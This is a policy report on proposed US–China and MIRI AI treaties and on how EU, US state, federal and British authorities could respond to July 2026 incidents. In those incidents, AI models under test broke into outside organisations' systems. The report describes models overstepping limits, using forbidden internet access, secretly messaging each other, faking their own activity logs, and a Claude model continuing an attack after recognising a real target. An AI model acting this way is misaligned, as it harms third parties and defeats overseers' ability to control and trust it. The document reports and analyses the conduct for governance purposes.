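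The channel also has a domestic weakness, because the US government can share only what it knows. Neither federal nor California law clearly requires a lab to report an escape that harms nobody, so a company could keep silent about an incident the two governments wanted to discuss.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would also use the dialogue to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would help prepare for a treaty, because two governments cannot enforce a common safety standard if they measure danger differently.

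After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, which he said "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As he described it, the agreement is a promise about how the two countries' armed forces behave and would not affect how OpenAI or DeepSeek trains a model. He mentioned no way to check it. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

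### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has drafted a full treaty. MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

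The draft sets its limits by the number of computing operations used in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
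| Above 10^23, when further training a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban would start at one hundredth of the usual American threshold for a frontier model. The five leading labs could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones of similar size.

#### Finding and watching the chips

A limit on training is useful only if governments can detect a breach. The draft therefore focuses on chips, which are expensive, specialised and hard to make. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

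Companies could still own their chips and use them for permitted work. Inspectors would check that work using cameras, power and heat measurements, and reruns of the computations that operators had declared. A facility would have to switch off its chips if inspectors could not verify how it was using them. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

The cluster limit is based on how long a small hidden cluster would take to break the ban. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A large declared cluster could break the ban much faster. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have reached 10^24 operations in little more than an hour. An annual inspection would be useless against a run that short, which is why the draft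 requires continuous monitoring.

Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s from their size and power use. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Enforcing their limit of 16 H100s would therefore depend on sales records, police work and informants as well as satellites.

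#### Research limits

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. The paper uses an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10^24 operations could achieve in five years what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 now, so a fixed cap would permit the models it was meant to prevent. The draft would therefore restrict research on more efficient training methods and chips, and have governments interview researchers and monitor where they work.

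A ban on publishing algorithms is probably the hardest part of an agreement to enact in the United States. Publishing an algorithm is a form of speech, and a court could find that the ban violated the First Amendment. Since 1946, Congress has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule can constitutionally apply to ideas that private people develop on their own.

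#### Inspections and breaches

A government that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to an undeclared site. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of approval, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Under MIRI's draft, an inspection would need approval by consensus of an executive council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China. Read literally, the draft would let either country veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. MIRI's draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both countries use satellites and other intelligence, and by forbidding them to hide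 relevant activity from each other's surveillance.

Parties would first respond to a breach with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could take "Protective Actions" to disrupt the project, which might include disabling its chips. The draft also applies this to countries outside the treaty, because its premise is that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.

Such threats would be more credible against a small country than against the United States or China. Neither of those two is likely to attack the other's data centres over ambiguous evidence, and a mistaken attack could start a war. Compliance by the two main parties would have to rely largely on each one's fear of what the other would do if the treaty collapsed.

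#### Whether the cost is justified

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, expose commercial and state secrets to inspectors, and create powers that governments could abuse. They also say the political will for it did not exist. They think the plan is worth these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable and see no other reliable way to avoid it.

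Someone who accepts that estimate could still prefer a shorter pause, or hope to use AI to solve the safety problems. The paper argues that early systems capable of this work may not be trustworthy enough to do it. Someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000 will find the plan excessive. The disagreement is mainly about the size and timing of the danger, and treaty wording cannot resolve it.

One of the draft's assumptions has also weakened. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, running existing models seemed unlikely to bring superintelligence much closer. Labs now use their models for a growing share of their own research. A treaty negotiated in 2027 would therefore need to monitor how companies train models and also what the models do, which is much harder, according to the paper.

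### Narrower agreements

A draft from two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes fewer institutions and controls. It also seeks a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, and it borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Its central rule is a single cap on computing power. It leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations and would not gather the world's chips into registered facilities.

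Governments could agree on that text more quickly, but they would trust it less. An American president would have to tell the labs to stop without knowing whether a Chinese company had stopped too. Intelligence agencies could spot the largest data centres from outside, but they could not tell from a building's power use whether its chips were training a new model or serving customers. MIRI's plan is so intrusive because it requires chip monitoring, but that monitoring would also let each side believe that the other had stopped.

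A much smaller treaty could require governments to warn each other about escaped models and stolen weights. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is an encouraging precedent. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and it entered into force a month later. The process was quick because the convention required states to share information but did not regulate their reactors.

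An AI version would make the US-China incident channel a legal obligation. It would also give Congress a reason to require incident reports from labs, because the government could not keep its promise without them. It would not limit what anyone could build. MIRI's staged plan also begins with transparency and confidence-building, so even advocates of a full halt could support this first step.

### Two treaties that reached companies

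The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention both led to duties for private firms, but at very different speeds.

| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Talks began | 1982 on the ozone layer; December 1986 on the Protocol itself | 1980 |
| Opened for signature | September 1987 | January 1993 |
| Entered into force | January 1989 | April 1997 |
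| Verification | Governments report production and trade; no routine international inspections | Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections |
| Withdrawal | One year's notice, after at least four years under the limits | 90 days' notice, if extraordinary events threaten a country's supreme interests |
| Main US statute | Clean Air Act amendments, 1990 | Implementation Act, 1998 |

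The Montreal Protocol entered into force about two years after talks on it began, and seven years after the first talks on the ozone layer. The chemical weapons treaty took 17 years. If the United States and China began negotiating in January 2027, a treaty would enter into force in early 2029 at the two-year pace and in 2044 at the 17-year pace. By MIRI's estimate of algorithmic progress, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of nine in the first two years.

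Scher and colleagues cite both American statutes as evidence that the United States can make private industry carry out treaty commitments, but the 1998 Act limits inspections in ways that could weaken an AI treaty. International inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter a private plant, and the president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. A president could easily use the same exception to keep inspectors out of data centres that serve the Pentagon, and other governments would demand one as well.

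Any AI treaty should copy the Montreal Protocol's rule that parties can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, without asking every country to ratify again. Amendments that add new chemicals still need ratification. MIRI's draft goes further and lets the head of the technical body change a training threshold in an emergency, with immediate effect for 30 days.

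Changes made by a treaty body might not automatically become American law. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties about a pesticide was not law that American courts could enforce. If a treaty body lowered the AI threshold, a lab could argue that the old threshold still applied until Congress or an authorised agency changed it. The implementing statute would need to give an agency that power in advance.

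Verification has worked better for routine matters than for deliberate cheating. Inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles. But no country has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because accusing another state is politically risky. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and the other parties' main collective penalty was to suspend its voting rights in 2021.

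### Where the comparison with AI fails

Scientists can check compliance with the ozone treaty independently by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air for other countries to measure. Once it is finished, someone can copy the resulting model onto a few drives, and closing the data centre will not delete those copies.

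Manufacturers could also replace the ozone-damaging chemicals. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. A frontier lab has no substitute to sell if a treaty forbids its next model. Chemical companies accepted chemical weapons inspections because weapons were a tiny part of their business and countries outside the treaty would face trade restrictions. A treaty on frontier AI would restrict an AI company's main business.

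Governments also had reasons to give up chemical weapons. Modern armies can protect themselves against most of them and have other ways to destroy a target. The United States and China both expect AI to bring them military and economic power, so each would lose far more by keeping an AI agreement while the other cheated than by doing the same under a chemical weapons ban.

A treaty on chemical weapons can also remain useful despite some violations. Syria's attacks killed many people but did not make the treaty worthless elsewhere. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, one successful violation of an AI treaty could kill everyone, so verification would have to be close to perfect. An imperfect treaty could still do a lot of good if the aim is only to reduce accidents or theft.

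Advanced chip production would be easier to inspect than chemical production because it is concentrated in a handful of factories. Thousands of plants around the world can make industrial chemicals, whereas one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print them. However, China is building its own supply chain, and chips already sold are spread across many countries. Scher and colleagues think monitoring devices built into chips could eventually replace many on-site inspectors, but they expect it to take two to five years to develop versions secure enough to withstand a hostile government.

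## What could each authority do about the same incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. By early December several authorities had demanded documents and California had sued OpenAI, but no regulator was known to have fined either lab or restricted a model because of the incidents.

### What the companies disclosed

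OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the Hugging Face break-in. The company had turned off some of their usual safeguards to test their full hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

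The trouble started in May, when copies of the research model working on separate tasks found a way to leave each other messages, which OpenAI had not intended. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, along with forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed. The main intrusion into Hugging Face began on 10 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July.

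OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

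Anthropic considers the incident closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That is a fair description of the open connection, but a less fair one of the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so regulators would probably never have heard of the intrusions if Anthropic had kept quiet. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its incident. But according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they covered only 18 days and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it responded. A regulator would therefore have to find out for itself what OpenAI knew in May and whether it should have stopped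 the tests.

### The European Union

The Next Web reports that the EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that in August the European Commission, with its new enforcement powers, sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the AI Act.

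OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control, according to the European Commission. The panel's experts were concerned that many incidents might go unreported.

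On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both labs, which could open that month or in January. The Commission had opened neither by 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

#### The research exemption

The main legal dispute is about Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". It also reports that a Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide,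 and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The virus comparison is a good reason to regulate containment, but the Act's wording gives it little support. OpenAI never supplied its research model to anyone, so it did not place the model on the market. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that the test became real-world testing when the models reached live systems. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accident hardly fits that definition.

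The Commission has a stronger argument about models already on sale, because the exemption ends at release. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe before the July tests, the exemption would not cover that model's part in the intrusion. For Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the exemption also depends on whether each test came before or after the model's European launch. Stanciuc relays Bloomberg's report that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which suggests that the Commission may rely on Article 55's duty to manage risks from development.

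#### Timing and penalties

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, a year after the labs' duties began, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. All the disclosed intrusions happened during that year, so the labs could argue that fining them would be retroactive punishment, which EU law generally forbids. The Commission could reply that the duties already existed and only the power to punish was new. It would have a stronger case if it found that poor containment had continued after 2 August.

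Neither defence would excuse a lab for misleading investigators now. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own". A lab could still contest a request about exempt research, but it would risk a fine if it withheld the answer.

A Commission decision could take years. The procedural rules, in force since 10 August and reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, give a lab access to the Commission's file. The Commission took about two years to investigate and fine X under the EU's law on online platforms. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029.

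The Commission's staff also have other work to do. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Euronews (2026) that the Commission must not devote all its enforcement resources to hacking and loss of control. A fine could also provoke the US government. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under its digital competition law.

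Even if the Commission won, it could not directly control a research model that OpenAI keeps in California. It could restrict GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe or accept a binding promise from OpenAI to improve its test security everywhere, and the promise would do more to prevent another escape.

### California

California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed, so only the law's deception clause could have required a report.

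The clause on deception is harder to dismiss, because METR found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. The law exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing hacking skill, so that exemption probably does not apply. The clause also requires that catastrophic risk had materially risen. It would be awkward for OpenAI to deny this after calling the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

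METR and OpenAI published these findings 16 days after Snow spoke, so he could not have drawn on them in his answer. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but this incident may still have been reportable. If it was, and the 15-day reporting period began on 20 July, the report was due on 4 August.

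Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify. SB 53 almost certainly did not require the company to report them, because the models hurt nobody and did not deceive Anthropic to escape its controls.

Neither lab is publicly known to have filed an incident report, but either could have done so. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state will not publish its first summary until 2027, according to CalMatters (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

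Legislators also had to rely on what the companies chose to tell them. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's representative says the incidents affected no customer data. Anthropic's written account, however, describes Claude reaching a database of real data at another company. The representative may have meant data belonging to Anthropic's customers, but her answer did not make that clear.

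The attorney general, Rob Bonta, could still use SB 53 if OpenAI broke its own safety framework. His September subpoena could reveal what staff knew in May, which METR and Redwood largely did not examine. His November nuisance suit could lead a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models.

A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, Bot Mutiny reports, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless. That law mainly targets people who knowingly enter a system without permission, so the nonprofit will have to argue that it applies even though no person at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face.

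Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The bill's shutdown requirement might not have helped, because OpenAI's leaders did not realise until 19 July that anything needed shutting down. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but its leaders have since called for a stronger SB 53, according to Mission Local.

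### New York, Illinois and other states

The New York and Illinois frontier laws were not in force at the time of the incident. Illinois's governor signed the state's law on 6 July, four days before the main intrusion began. Both laws copy California's definition, so the same dispute about deception would have arisen under them. New York's new office could avoid that dispute in future by writing a rule that covers escapes even when they hurt nobody.

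States without frontier laws could still act under general law. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August told it to preserve all materials about the intrusion and said it might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's subpoena followed three weeks later. None of these states had to show that the incident met SB 53's definition before asking questions.

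### Federal law and the FRONTIER Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and has sent both labs civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the FTC sent them on 14 October to obtain documents about safety incidents. The FTC can act if a lab misled consumers or caused them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

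The Commerce Department could have restricted exports of OpenAI's models, as it did with Anthropic's in June. But an export licence would not have made a test inside OpenAI's own network safer.

The FRONTIER Act could not have applied because its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. If it had been law, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if no one was injured. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have had to report its incidents, because its models were pursuing the task they had been given, but on real systems that the company had not meant them to reach.

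An emergency order would have required an imminent catastrophic risk. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight could qualify if it threatened mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The secretary of commerce could reasonably have made a preliminary finding of such a risk while the models were spreading through Hugging Face's servers, because many companies depend on that platform. But the managers who could have alerted the secretary did not yet know what was happening.

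When OpenAI found out, it began stopping the tests, and it later deactivated and encrypted the research model. The secretary must withdraw an order once the risk has passed, so a final order would have been hard to justify. A provisional order might still have been useful, because it could have kept the model out of use for up to 45 days while officials checked OpenAI's containment.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious records. The known intrusions were already over, so the secretary would have had little basis for an order.

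The bill's independent verification organizations might have made more difference. With continuing access to OpenAI's records, one of them might have seen the warnings from late May. The bill would have required that organization to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, but the organization would first have had to understand the warnings better than OpenAI's own managers did.

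### Britain and international agreements

No British frontier AI law required either lab to report, and AISI could not demand the models. Ministers proposed their new powers over AI-related cyber risks only in October. If a model had broken into a British company, police could have investigated under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. But the hacking offence in that Act requires a person who knows the access is unauthorised, so prosecutors would have faced the same problem as the plaintiff in California. The data protection regulator could have acted only if the incident had involved personal data covered by British law.

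OpenAI's first account of the incident cites a finding by Britain's AISI that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to sustain long, complex hacking operations. Britain could produce evidence of the danger, but it could not make OpenAI improve its test security.

No treaty applied either. The Council of Europe's convention was not in force, and it exempts most research. The United States and China did not agree to create their incident channel until September. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, listed Anthropic's incidents in its public monitor (*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, 2026), but an entry there imposes no duties.

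### The fines compared

The EU calculates its maximum fine from a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, so a fine in 2026 could reach 3 per cent of that, or about $390 million. The maximum in 2027 would be $30 million higher for each $1 billion that revenue grew in 2026.

In 2025, OpenAI earned $1 million, the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation, about every 40 minutes. California would have to prove 390 violations to match the EU's maximum. New York or Illinois would have to prove 131, because violations after the first can cost $3 million each. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single continuing breach would have to last 390 days to reach the same amount.

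The American totals depend heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose that each law had required OpenAI to report the forbidden internet access, that the deadline ran from 26 May, and that OpenAI reported nothing until 21 July. The report would have been 41 days late under California's 15-day deadline and 53 days late under the 72-hour deadline in the other American texts.

| Law | Basic maximum | Late report, if each day counts | What the sum omits |
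|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $390 million | $390 million, with no daily increase | Restriction or withdrawal of a model |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $41 million | Other violations; court orders under general law |
| New York and Illinois laws | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $157 million | Other violations; court orders under general law |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million per violation per day | $53 million | Other violations; court orders to comply |
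| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | Does not apply to a late report | Prison for wilful violations |

The state figures are the least certain, because those laws do not specify that each day is a separate violation. If a court counted by the day, New York's maximum would be about three times the federal one. If the deadline ran from 20 July instead, OpenAI could have avoided a penalty for late reporting by notifying the authorities when it told the public. The EU figure is also a maximum. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a breach, and a first fine would probably be much lower.

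A lab that defied a provisional emergency order for its full 45 days could owe $450 million, more than the EU's maximum.

Losing a market could cost more than any of these fines. If OpenAI earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, about $2.6 billion a year, a complete two-month ban would cost it roughly $430 million. A court order to redesign its tests could also slow its research, although nobody can reliably estimate the cost of that in advance.

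An investigation can be expensive even without a penalty. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had already filed to sell shares to the public. A company that has filed to do this must tell investors about material legal risks, and investors may then pay less for its shares.

OpenAI also delayed its frontier training runs after the incident, apparently without an order from any authority. If OpenAI spent $100 million a day on computing, roughly what Anthropic spends, and a tenth of that capacity was idle for a week, the delay would have cost about $70 million. That is more than the penalty for the late report under either the California law or the FRONTIER Act.

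## Does a duty written in one place change what labs do elsewhere?

The authorities that responded to the July incidents work under different laws, but each lab trains one set of models and tests them once for the whole world. A duty written into EU or California law can therefore change what a lab does everywhere. In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the best-known version of this the Brussels effect. It is de facto when companies follow EU rules worldwide because separate versions of a product would cost more, and de jure when lawmakers elsewhere copy the rules. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, led to both.

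### When companies apply one standard everywhere

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) built on Bradford's conditions to forecast how the AI Act, then a proposal, would spread. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU market under the new rules and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. Five conditions make it more likely to do both.

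| Condition | Why it matters | Frontier models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A large market served by multinational companies | Leaving is expensive | Holds: about 450 million people and a handful of global labs |
| Rules stricter than those elsewhere | Otherwise there is nothing to spread | Holds in part: the EU covers more risks, but Illinois will require stricter audits |
| Capacity to write and enforce good rules | Companies can ignore a rule that nobody enforces | Doubtful: few staff, and no power to fine labs until August 2026 |
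| Demand and supply that barely react to the rules | The market does not shrink when costs rise | Probably holds for the best models, since open alternatives are months behind |
| A high cost of keeping separate versions | One version for everyone is cheaper | Holds for training, but not for filters or paperwork |

The last condition depends heavily on the kind of duty. Suppose an EU rule requires a safeguard that would cost a lab $100 million to apply outside the EU over a model's life. If the lab has to train the safeguard into the model, a separate model for other markets might cost $500 million, so the lab will sell the EU version everywhere. If the safeguard is a filter that engineers can switch off by country for $2 million, the lab saves $98 million by using it only in the EU.

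Some duties have effects outside the jurisdiction that imposes them, regardless of cost. A lab that has tested a model for the EU already has the results when it releases that model elsewhere, and anyone can read a framework published online to comply with California law.

Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident of a de facto effect for products the draft classed as high-risk, such as medical devices. The draft had no specific duties for foundation models (their term for general-purpose models), but they thought there might still be a de facto effect if compliance required fundamental changes to the models. The duties that legislators later added do not dictate how a lab builds a model, so labs have had little reason to choose between two designs. The forecast was more accurate about types of requirement. It listed risk management, record-keeping and transparency among those most likely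 to spread, and the labs' documents now show these spreading.

### One framework for two laws

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* both as its safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. It also uses its report on each new model as a Model Report in Europe and a transparency report in California.

The document combines material from the two laws. It covers the Code's four mandatory risks, including harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not mention. Its definition of severe harm uses SB 53's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which are not in the AI Act. So each law has influenced how a lab describes its duties under the other.

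Only a few steps in OpenAI's document apply solely in Europe. For models under the AI Act, OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month. It will write a remediation plan if it finds that it has departed from the Code, and the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. These steps concern paperwork and management, and OpenAI does not limit any of the document's technical safeguards to Europe.

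Anthropic has a similar arrangement, though it published its legal document earlier.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Document for legal duties | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 |
| Laws it serves | SB 53 and the EU Code, among others | SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" |
| Risks covered | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | The same four, with sabotage by AI named alongside loss of control |
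| Separate voluntary policy | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |

Manipulation is the best test of European influence, because none of the three American frontier laws requires labs to assess it. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk, but the April 2025 version dropped the category. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared that version with the EU Code and did not find manipulation among OpenAI's listed categories. Manipulation returned in OpenAI's 2026 document. Anthropic's list of risks did not include manipulation when the company announced its compliance framework in December 2025, but Anthropic had added it by July 2026. The Code is the most likely reason for both changes.

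When a lab adds a risk to its framework because a law lists it, the lab's conduct may change little. OpenAI sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand.

SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, so California's attorney general might try to enforce a promise that OpenAI wrote for Europe in a document it uses for both laws. OpenAI could reply that an SB 53 framework concerns only catastrophic risk, which would probably exclude most of the manipulation section. The attorney general would have a stronger case over a promise about cyberattacks, a risk that both laws cover.

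Keeping legal and voluntary documents apart has the opposite effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses its own definition of catastrophic risk and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond the law. A lab probably cannot be fined under SB 53 for failing to follow a voluntary policy that exceeds its legal duties. The Midas Project based its February complaint on the wording of OpenAI's framework. A similar complaint today would have to rely on the document OpenAI wrote for regulators three months later.

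### The common core of nine texts

A CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026 found that all nine of the laws, bills and voluntary texts it examined include four measures: a safety framework, at least partial publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The texts differ much more on which models and harms these measures cover.

| | US state frontier laws and bills | EU rules |
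|---|---|---|
| Usual compute threshold | 10^26 operations, often with a revenue test | 10^25 operations for the safety duties; 10^23 for basic duties |
| Models that CSIS counted above it in May 2026 | 3 | About 18 |
| Smaller but dangerous models | Usually outside the law | The Commission can designate them |
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crime; most add loss of control | The same, plus manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
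| Scale of harm | More than 50 or 100 deaths, or $1 billion in damage | No such minimum; a single death can be a serious incident |

Both counts are probably too low, but the gap between them shows the effect of a threshold ten times lower.

Two laws that both require incident reporting can produce very different reports because they define harm differently. If someone used a chatbot's advice to fatally poison ten people, a lab that had signed the Code would have to report the deaths within ten days. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because the death toll is far below its threshold for a catastrophe and the lab had not lost control of the model.

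CSIS doubts that the common core came from Brussels. It points out that President Biden's October 2023 executive order set the 10^26 threshold while the EU was still negotiating its rules for general-purpose models, and that EU negotiators used the order as a benchmark. The same few companies also lobbied everywhere, and the same people worked on several texts. Yoshua Bengio backed California's SB 1047 before helping to lead work on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote the expert report behind SB 53.

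This is good evidence that Americans did not simply copy Europe. It has less bearing on the de facto effect, which concerns what companies do after a law exists. OpenAI's decision to put manipulation back in its framework is compatible with everything CSIS found about how the laws began.

### How American texts borrow from each other

Copying is much easier to trace within the United States. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then replaced its own text with one based on California's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois Act as modelled substantially on both states' laws. Bullock found that the June federal draft also copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions.

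The small differences, several of which Future of Privacy Forum identified, show who borrowed from whom.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois | June federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish framework changes within 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Company files ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes | No |
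| Catastrophe must come from a single incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model's deception of its developer can be a reportable incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Illinois took its reporting deadline and filing system from New York, though CSIS lists Illinois as having California's 15-day deadline. The federal drafters stayed closer to California's text but removed the requirement that an incident cause actual harm, a flaw in the definition that New York and Illinois had copied.

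The threshold of 10^26 operations came from Biden's executive order, which has been revoked, but the number remains in state law because legislators had adopted it. The wording of a duty can therefore stay in force elsewhere after the original duty has lapsed.

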